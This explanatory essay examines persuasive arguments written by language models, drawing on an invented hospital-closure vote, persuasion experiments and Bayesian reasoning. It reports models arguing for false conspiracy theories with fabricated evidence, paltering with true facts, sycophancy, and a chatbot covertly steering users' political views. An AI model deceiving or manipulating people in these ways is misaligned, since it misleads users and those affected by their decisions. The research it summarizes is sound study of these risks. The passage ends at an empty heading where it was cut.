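# Persuasive justifications written by language models, and the human role in decisions

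## What a justification is, and how a language model comes to write one

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask them for facts and also for reasons, such as the case for a policy or the grounds for refusing a grant. The resulting text can be fluent and correct in every sentence, but the same program will often produce an equally good text for the opposite option. This raises the questions of how useful such a text is to someone making a decision, and who has really made the decision once the text has influenced them.

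In an invented example, the board of a hospital in a country town must vote on whether to close its maternity unit, which handles 310 births a year. The next unit is 55 minutes away by road. Two of the four obstetricians' posts are vacant, and temporary doctors fill the gaps at high cost. A week before the meeting, one board member pastes the briefing papers into a chatbot and asks for the case for closing. The model writes a page arguing that with so few births the staff seldom see rare emergencies, that the temporary doctors don't know the team, and that the money would pay for more midwives at the larger unit. The member finds this convincing. She then asks for the case for keeping the unit open, and is also convinced by a page about births at the roadside in January, women who have no car, and the difficulty of hiring a new team once the old one has dispersed.

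### Justification, explanation and rationalization

Both pages are justifications. A justification gives reasons for an option, whether or not they led anyone to choose it. An explanation is an account of what actually produced a decision or an output. The page for closing does not explain a decision by the board, which has not voted yet. It also does not explain why the model produced it. The model wrote a case for closing because the member asked for one.

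Philosophers draw a similar distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons, for which somebody acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it. But if ministers introduced it to raise the value of their own shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity was not the government's motivating reason.

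The board could do the same. Suppose it votes to close because the chair wants the rooms for a surgical ward that earns money, and the secretary then copies the model's page into the public notice. Every sentence on the page may be true, and the page still justifies closing, but it does not explain the vote. Because the notice presents these reasons as the board's reasons for voting, they have become a rationalization: reasons that somebody finds after choosing and presents as if they had led to the choice.

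Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, point out that people often believe something first and quite properly look for its grounds afterwards. They reserve the word rationalization for cases where a distorting factor, such as self-interest, makes someone favour a conclusion and then also skews the search for arguments. In their example, Dana gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill and wants to keep it. She soon argues that the newspaper seller is a fool, that his papers were wet last week and that everyone does it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two symptoms of rationalization, though not a definition. The first is that Dana would have stayed about as confident without those arguments, whether she had other arguments or none. The second is that she would not have thought the arguments good enough if she had not wanted to keep the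 money.

The chair of the board shows both symptoms. If the argument about emergencies were taken away, the chair would still want the rooms and would turn to the argument about cost. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention in passing that even a strongly motivated person may have to give up a conclusion when they can't find a halfway plausible argument for it. A language model makes this less likely, since it can supply another argument within seconds.

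The member's difficulty is different, in that she has no favourite and finds both pages persuasive. Both pages may be right, because most reasons favour an option only to some extent. Philosophers call these pro tanto reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Both facts hold whatever the speaker does, just as the long drive and the rare emergencies are both real. The board needs to judge which of them weighs more, all things considered, and a page written for one side leaves that judgement out.

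### How a model produces an argument

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the model until it predicts well what comes next. The model then gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after any stretch of text. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows that a model at this stage does little more than continue text. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

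The request is part of the text that the model continues. When a user asks for the case for closing, the model is likely to write one, because that is what tends to follow such a request in human writing. If the user changes "for closing" to "against closing", the model is likely to argue the opposite. The procedure doesn't require the model to compare the two options first. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning starts from the same request.

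Post-training turns the pretrained program into an assistant. Much of its manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is training on human ratings. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same query and choose the better one. A reward model, which is a separate scoring program, learns to give answers scores that match these choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that preferred answers become more probable. The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry model:

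P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, annotators are equally likely to prefer either answer, and if A scores one point higher, they should prefer A about 73 percent of the time.

The score thus measures what annotators like. They like true answers when they can recognize them, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits the method with making models more truthful as well as more helpful. An annotator who compares two cases for closing the maternity unit may well reject the one that gets the driving time wrong. But both answers argue for closing because the query asked for that, so the annotator's choice doesn't show whether the unit should close. The training rewards the more convincing case for whichever side the query named. Lambert describes this stage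 as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

Developers now also train models with rewards that come from a check. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes this as using rule-based functions to compare a model's output with a reference answer. In mathematics, this rewards the model for correct answers, but the board's vote has no reference answer. A check could catch a wrong birth count on the member's page, but not a wrong view of how much 310 births should matter.

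### Who chooses the side

The member chose the side herself both times, so each page is an argument written on request. The companies regard this as a legitimate service. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants an argument for limiting city buildings to three stories (OpenAI, 2025). Refusing to write it would violate the spec's rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision in August 2026 and do not list this rule among the changes.

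Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude explains why a persuasive essay written on request is not a lie. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. A requested persuasive essay is a performative assertion, which both parties know does not directly express the writer's own views. Claude may add a caveat saying so.

This defence depends on what both parties know. It holds for the member who made the request, but not for colleagues who receive the page without that request, or for a user who never sees the instruction. OpenAI lets developers who build products on its models set a point of view, within its rules against deception. Its example is a chatbot instructed to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. A firm that sells planning software to hospitals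 could likewise instruct a model to favour closures, and the member would then mistake the firm's brief for the model's own assessment.

Suppose instead that she doesn't name a side but writes, "I don't see how we can keep this unit going. What do you think?" Her leaning may be enough to make the model argue for closing it, and she would then have a one-sided page that looks like the answer to an open question. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to fit an answer to what the user seems to believe or want, and Anthropic lists it among the things Claude should avoid.

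She might also ask, in neutral words, whether the unit should close. The model may then choose a side, recommend it and argue for it. Arguing for only one side is advocacy, whether someone assigned the side or the model chose it. OpenAI wants its models to have no agenda of their own, and it counts selective emphasis as a way of steering people. By default, it wants them to give the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence is. Anthropic does not forbid Claude to have or share views, but asks it to be wary of actively promoting them, because Claude talks with so many people that it could shift a whole society's opinions in a way that one person could not. When a model recommends something, it also matters whether the reasons it states are the ones that drove its answer, which researchers call faithfulness.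 This hardly matters when someone has asked the model to argue for a particular side.

### What reasons are for in a consequential decision

A decision is consequential when it has serious effects on people. Examples include decisions about benefits, grants, diagnoses and prison sentences, as well as the vote on the maternity unit. The vote affects the safety of several hundred women and babies a year, few of whom have any say in it, and the board could hardly reverse it once the staff had left.

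Before the vote, reasons can improve the choice. A member who has to state why 310 births are too few may discover that she does not know. Who or what wrote the reasons, and why, matters little for this purpose, as long as they are true and relevant and the opposing reasons are presented too. The member's two pages may serve her well as a list of points to check.

Once a decision is made, reasons let other people contest it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that people affected by an automated decision need to know both how the system reached its output and which goals and values are supposed to make the outcome right. They say people can accept the outcome, or find a suitable way to challenge it, only if they know those goals and values. Their example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned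 to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, until the project stopped in 2020. They sketch a sheet for jobseekers that lists the principles behind the system, and another that gives arguments for and against the claim that its errors could do harm. They distinguish these justifications from generated ones that merely rationalize a single output.

The board's notice shows the problem with publishing reasons that didn't drive the decision. Suppose a group of parents takes the published reasons at face value, has a doctor review ten years of emergencies, and shows that the unit handled them well. If the board had closed the unit for safety, it would have to think again. But because the chair wanted the rooms, the rebuttal changes nothing, and the secretary can ask the model for another page of reasons.

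In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) are less troubled by hidden motives. They hold that people subject to automated decisions have a claim to a justification, not an explanation, and they draw a comparison with higher courts. An appeal judge reviews the reasons the trial judge gave even if she suspects other motives, though evidence of a bribe would be an exception. The comparison is a good one, but it depends on the appeal court's power to overturn a ruling when the reasoning contains serious legal errors. Because of that power, the stated reasons have consequences whatever the motive behind them. A page that the hospital's board attaches to a vote it would have taken anyway has no such consequences.

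Babic and colleagues also argue that a justification must be good enough, not merely exist, because they can find one even for a decision that looks indefensible. They imagine a transplant queue in which fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, stand ahead of fifty healthy Black patients in their twenties. This order could be defended on the grounds that a random draw produced it. Judging whether a justification is good enough takes moral reasoning, which they doubt anyone should automate.

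Reasons also make someone answerable. Kolářová and Schmude argue that if an institution states its norms and then fails to live up to them, others can hold it responsible. The board's members can lose their seats or face an inquiry, unlike a language model, but they can answer for the page only if they have checked it and are prepared to defend it as their own. Kolářová and Schmude would not leave the checking to the people affected, because individual complaints cannot cure a fault that runs through a whole system. They hold that the institutions that govern have the duty to find it.

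## How well models argue for whichever side they are given

The board member found two opposite pages convincing, but that doesn't prove a model can argue convincingly for any option, because closing the maternity unit and keeping it open are both reasonable choices and a competent writer could make a fair case for either. In a stricter test, one model would argue both sides of the same question, each person would hear one side chosen at random, and researchers would measure how far opinions move. The test would also include options with very little to be said for them. Several large experiments in 2025 and 2026 were close to this.

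### False theories and wrong answers

Conspiracy theories suit such a test because most of them are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people. An automated fact-check classed 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a language model. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they let it invent evidence. Because everyone started out unsure, the model had about as much room to raise belief as to lower it.

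The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training. The 1,092 participants' belief in the theory averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, and the difference in size between the two effects could have been due to chance. The second experiment, with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, gave almost the same result, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four of the most advanced models of the time. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories, but the other three usually complied and changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had.

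| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The averages don't show that large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The false case persuaded many people that there might be something in the theory, while the case against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

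In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments of the model that misled them slightly stronger than those of the model that argued against the theory (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and said it gave them more new information. They judged the two models about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more in the group that was misled. Costello and colleagues suggest that people found the misleading model more agreeable because they already half believed the theory, whereas the opposing model had to contradict them.

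Quiz answers are easier to check during a conversation than conspiracy theories, because many people know the answer or can work it out. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten questions with two answer choices each. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a partner, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for successful persuasion. The quiz-takers knew that their partner's advice might not be helpful.

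People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. This rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 percent, still more than half, when it argued for the wrong one. Human partners had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78 percent and lowering it to 62. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was about as persuasive as the human partners overall, but like Claude it lowered accuracy more than it raised it. A model can argue for a wrong answer with some success, but people who have their own reasons for choosing the right answer often keep to it.

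### Where the persuasion comes from

These arguments seem to persuade mostly through the number of factual claims they contain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. The models argued for 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, using one of eight randomly assigned strategies in each conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points.

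Two better-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction: restating the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out the listener's own experiences. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

Most of these figures come from conversations, in which a model can answer each doubt as it arises, but the board member only read a page. Some participants in the same study read a single 200-word message, and a conversation with the same model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than the message. This implies that the written message had an effect of about seven points. The board member would probably shift her view more if she argued with the chatbot than if she only read its case.

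Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared models with expert persuaders. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised it by 6.9 points, and the models outperformed them by 5.9 points.

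The canvassers were also less persuasive than Claude Opus 4.6 when raising money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised money for seven years. In a separate experiment, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with Claude raised it by 21 pence.

The researchers then tried to close the gap between debaters and models. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them, see how each of their own earlier conversations had gone, and read what the model would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their one-point gain could have been due to chance. Limiting the length and speed of the model's replies worked much better. In ordinary use, the model wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took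 a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it persuaded people no better than the coached debaters did.

The debaters had picked positions they considered easy to defend, so this comparison is more about skill than the ability to argue for anything. It may still help explain why a model's pages look so well prepared. A model can take seconds to list a dozen points for closing the hospital unit and as many for keeping it open, while a member of staff might need an afternoon to collect the first dozen.

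Liu and colleagues propose a different source of persuasion, which is confident language. Claude used more absolute words than people did, such as "completely" and "totally", and this accounted statistically for part of its advantage in the quiz. The 2026 experiments do not support this as a general explanation, because the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still won. Confidence may matter more in a short exchange about a trivia question than in a 15-minute discussion of policy.

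Arguments that rely on many claims tend to contain more wrong ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found 81 percent accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to argue from facts and evidence, and 78 percent were accurate under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

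The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of asking models for so many claims. Listeners rarely notice them, however. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

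### What works in favour of the truth

Forbidding false claims considerably weakened the case for conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' third experiment, with 818 people, even if such claims add little to an argument. The researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was given. Its arguments against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect.

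Part of this drop came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. In many of these, it set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Overall, the failed conversations lowered belief by 14 points. In the rest, the model's effect was 64 percent as large as that of the unrestricted GPT-4o.

A model can therefore mislead people with statements that are mostly true. It can pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them next to each other so that the reader draws a false conclusion, a practice known as paltering. For example, the page for closing the maternity unit could report that two of the four obstetricians' posts are vacant, omit that the hospital stopped advertising them last spring, and still pass a line-by-line fact-check.

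GPT-5.2 resisted more strongly, even without an instruction to be accurate. When researchers asked it to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations. In 62 percent it argued against the theory, and in most of the rest it refused. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task in 97 percent of conversations, Grok 4 in 94 percent and Gemini 3 Pro in 88 percent. A developer can evidently build a capable model that usually won't argue for such theories, but in early 2026 three of the four leading developers in the experiment had not done so.

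Corrections also worked. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, included an admission of deceit, and came from a source that had the whole conversation to work from. The board member will get no such correction unless a colleague happens to check her page.

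People can also correct for a bad adviser themselves if they notice its errors. In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because of questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz-takers had stayed confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice on other questions 60 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. Noticing an error is difficult in a decision like the board's, where nobody can look up the right answer.

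Participants' willingness to post leaned further towards the truth than their beliefs did. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it, though nobody posted anything. After hearing the case against the theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After hearing the case for it, willingness to post in support rose by less than 9 points with Claude and with Grok, increases that could be due to chance, and showed no clear change with Gemini. Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood could damage their reputation. If so, a board member who has to defend the page at an open meeting may be more cautious about it than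 one who only reads it at home.

### How far the effect reaches

In all these experiments, people were placed in a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use instead. They built a chatbot with the features of commercial ones, and 3,160 people used it for everyday tasks for twelve weeks. The first four weeks included no attempt at persuasion. During the next eight, the chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) in one group, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

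Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert method would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert argument had little chance to work, because the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations and four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject. Even among the people it did reach, its estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. One reason is that the covert arguments were short, with about 54 words on basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. When the researchers had the same models argue about basic income openly in a separate test, both were highly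 persuasive. Even in the covert version, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These findings suggest limits to what a company could achieve by quietly adjusting a general-purpose chatbot. They apply less to the hospital board, because the member asked for the argument and so is closer to the people in the open conversation. The invented firm whose planning software favours closures is a harder case. Its instructions are secret, like those in the field experiment, but nearly every conversation with such software concerns the question on which the firm wants to persuade people, so the software would have many of the opportunities to persuade that Velez and colleagues' chatbot lacked.

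In the open conversation, people who had supported basic income moved by 0.42 standard deviations when the chatbot argued against it, and opponents moved by 0.22 when it argued in favour. A model may argue ably for either side and still be more persuasive for one of them.

Most of the effect also wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed policy with models and with human experts, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The hospital's vote is a week away, so its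 members would vote while much of the effect remained, and the unit would still be closed after the effect had faded.

### Positions a model already favours

A model asked a neutral question often gives the same answer each time, and it might argue less well against that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each of 300 questions five times and treated a model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then discarded every question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. The models argued both for and against their own answers, alone and in debates with one another, and a fifth model judged the arguments.

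The judge sided with a model more often when the model defended the answer it had already given. But the researchers also had another model, GPT-5, compare the arguments each model had written for and against its own answer to the same question. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

These results are consistent with each other if the judge shared the debaters' leanings. Models learn from similar text and may well give similar answers to a moral dilemma, in which case the side they favour would win more often even with weaker arguments. Carro and colleagues added the direct comparison partly because a judge's own beliefs can affect its verdicts. No people judged the arguments, so the study can't show whether human readers would notice a difference. The conspiracy experiments give some reason to doubt that they would. GPT-4o would presumably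 have called most of those theories false if asked neutrally, yet it raised belief when arguing for them about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them.

A model's leaning may matter more when it refuses to argue for a position, or does so only with false claims, than when it writes poorly. GPT-5.2 argued against the position it was meant to defend, which no reader could miss. A half-hearted defense would be harder to detect, and the member could easily mistake it for a sign that there is little to say for that side.

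### What the developers permit

As the first section explained, Anthropic does not count a requested persuasive essay as a lie. OpenAI reaches a similar position in a different way. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version of OpenAI's document. The user-level rules, which are defaults that a user may change, include that the model should not lie and that it should take an objective point of view. Someone who asks for the case for closing the unit has asked for an exception to the rule on objectivity. Another user-level rule is that the model should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum.

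The same list has a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, and it can apply to text that closely resembles ordinary advocacy. A campaigner who requests and signs a page against closing the maternity unit is engaged in ordinary advocacy. The same page may become manipulation if somebody orders a thousand versions, each written to sway a particular voter. The model often has only the request to go on, which may not show which use the person intends.

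Anthropic draws a comparable line. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) says Claude should give balanced information on political questions by default, and it offers a rough test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, something is probably wrong. A page that the board member requested passes this test easily, because she knows what the model is doing.

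The conversations about conspiracy theories would fail this test. The participants had not asked for a one-sided case and did not know that the model was following an instruction, so nobody could argue that both sides understood the exercise. Claude Opus 4.6 still tried to persuade them nearly every time, and about two-fifths of its claims were false. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Their rules describe what Anthropic is aiming for, and a user can't rely on them to predict what a model will do when someone instructs it firmly.

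### For which options the claim holds

A model can argue convincingly for most options on which informed people disagree, and also for many false claims that the listener cannot easily check. Its arguments move the average person by between 5 and 25 points out of 100, depending on the model and the subject, and a fair number of people change sides. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to a model.

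The claim is weakest for options that conflict with something the listener already knows, as the quiz-takers' answers show. Refusals also limit it, but only some models refuse, and mainly when asked to argue for something plainly false. Refusals offer little protection in a dispute like the one over the maternity unit, where OpenAI's rules require the model to write either case. Telling the model to keep to the truth would improve both of the member's pages by removing errors such as an invented driving time or a wrong birth count. But the model could still leave things out, and neither page would be much harder to write, because there are enough true facts about the unit to support both.

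The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public with no duty to decide anything. Board members know their hospital and have colleagues to argue with and a week to check what they read, so a single page would probably sway them less than these figures suggest. It may still influence them most on points they know least about, such as how often a rare emergency occurs in a unit of that size.

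## How much a requested argument should change your mind

Experiments on persuasion measure how much arguments change people's minds, not how much they should. An argument that a model wrote on request should usually not change a reader's mind much. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A capable model can write a convincing case for a bad option almost as often as for a good one, so a convincing case is only weak evidence that the option is good.

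### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, uses it as a multiplier:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so even odds mean 50 percent and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75 percent. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Milgrom (1981) called one piece of news more favourable than another if it leaves people with higher expectations whatever they believed before, as long as they weren't already certain. He proved that this happens exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher for every pair of a better and a worse possibility. The likelihood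 ratio is the probability of the news if the better possibility is true, divided by its probability if the worse one is true. If news is equally probable whatever the truth is, it is neutral and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Suppose a hospital board member thinks closing the maternity unit is as likely to be right as wrong, and a model's arguments convince her for 95 percent of good options and 90 percent of bad ones. If the model's argument for closure convinces her, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, and her belief that closure is right should rise from 50 percent to about 51. An aide's arguments convince her for 70 percent of good options and 20 percent of bad ones. If the aide's argument for closure convinces her instead, the ratio is 3.5 and her belief should rise to about 78 percent. The aide convinces her less often, whether the option is good or bad, but his success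 is stronger evidence because he usually fails when the option is bad.

| Writer | Convinces her when the option is good | Convinces her when it is bad | Her belief after a convincing case | Her belief after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Aide | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

The model's failures are more informative than its successes. It fails for 5 percent of good options and 10 percent of bad ones, so a failure halves the odds and lowers her belief to about 33 percent. If half the options are good, the model fails in only 7 or 8 of every 100 attempts. A refusal to write the case is harder to interpret, because a developer may have trained the model to avoid the whole subject. It counts against the option only if the model refuses to argue for bad options more often than good ones.

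These percentages are invented, and no experiment has measured them for decisions like the board's. A likelihood ratio near 1 is plausible for claims that readers can't easily check, since GPT-4o raised belief in mostly false conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered such belief. For easier questions, the quiz allows a rough estimate. Claude's arguments corrected 40 percent of the answers that people would otherwise have got wrong (12 points out of 30) and led people to change 21 percent of the answers they would have got right (15 out of 70) to wrong ones. If nobody moved against Claude's advice, the ratio was about 1.9.

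That is much better than 1.06, but most people had the right answer to begin with, so Claude still caused 15 mistakes for every 12 it corrected. If it argued for right and wrong answers equally often, a person who switched after talking to it had probably given up a correct answer.

### Readers who refuse to be convinced

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from his own reading. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young, and it seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals made him feel silly for doubting the book, and this continued for several more rounds.

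Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks, several of them nearly as gifted as Velikovsky. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so most had to be false. He concluded that in ancient history a false argument could convince him as easily as a true one, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone insists on giving him a good argument for a different account of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness and defends it in Bayesian terms. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should keep his earlier belief.

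A chatbot makes his test easy to repeat. The board member could ask it to argue for options she knows are bad, such as closing the larger unit an hour away and sending its patients to hers. If those pages convince her too, she has reason to trust her own 90 percent less. She already has one such result, because the pages for closing the unit and for keeping it open both convinced her, and only one of those can be the better choice.

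Alexander limits the attitude to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. But he grants that only people who never acquire it can find out that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. For example, a law student who commented on the essay had researched the history of eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved, up to the US Supreme Court, had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. The court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, and the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Anyone who ignored the arguments and deferred to eminent people would have approved of sterilization.

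The attitude also requires another source to rely on. Alexander can defer to archaeologists about the Bronze Age, but no profession has a settled view on whether this unit should close. If the member refuses to be persuaded by any argument, she is left with her earlier opinion, which may be no more reliable than the model's argument.

### The clever arguer

The best-known version of the argument applies to one's own reasoning as much as to other people's. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs on the boxes give some evidence of which one it is. For instance, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A clever arguer sells his services to the owner of box B, who outbids the owner of the other box. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the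 space above with signs that point to box B. A curious inquirer would list the signs on both boxes before writing a conclusion.

The arguer's conclusion depends on who paid him and would have been the same wherever the diamond was. When a user requests an argument, the request likewise fixes the conclusion in advance. One reader objected that people's conclusions are not so fixed. Someone who pencils in 65 when an unbiased estimate would be 45 may end up at 55 after looking at the evidence, and repeated corrections may eventually remove the bias. This fairly describes a scientist with a favourite theory, but not a model following a request, because only the person who made the request can revise the conclusion.

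*Against the Bottom Line*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes how somebody reached the conclusion in the first place. Once someone has decided whether to fix their car's brakes, clever arguments made up afterwards won't change the result, so what matters is how well that way of deciding usually works. The same applies to requests. If the member asks for the case for closing because twenty years in the hospital have persuaded her of it, that experience supports the conclusion. But she has already taken it into account, so she would be counting it twice if she treated the model's page as independent support.

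dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, makes a different reply. Writing a convincing argument takes some doing, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't manage it. A success is therefore slightly more likely when the claim is true. The worked example agrees with this, since 1.06 is more than 1. But the reply relies on the arguer's resources being ordinary, and anyone with a chatbot now has a writer that can look through far more material than a hired advocate could, in seconds.

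dkl9 adds that a person who can easily be convinced of false things is convinced by the wrong things. This is a useful reminder that the likelihood ratio depends on the reader as well as the writer. An experienced obstetrician might find the same model's arguments convincing for 60 percent of good options and 15 percent of bad ones. For her, a convincing page would have a ratio of 4 and should raise an even belief to 80 percent.

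### How true facts can mislead

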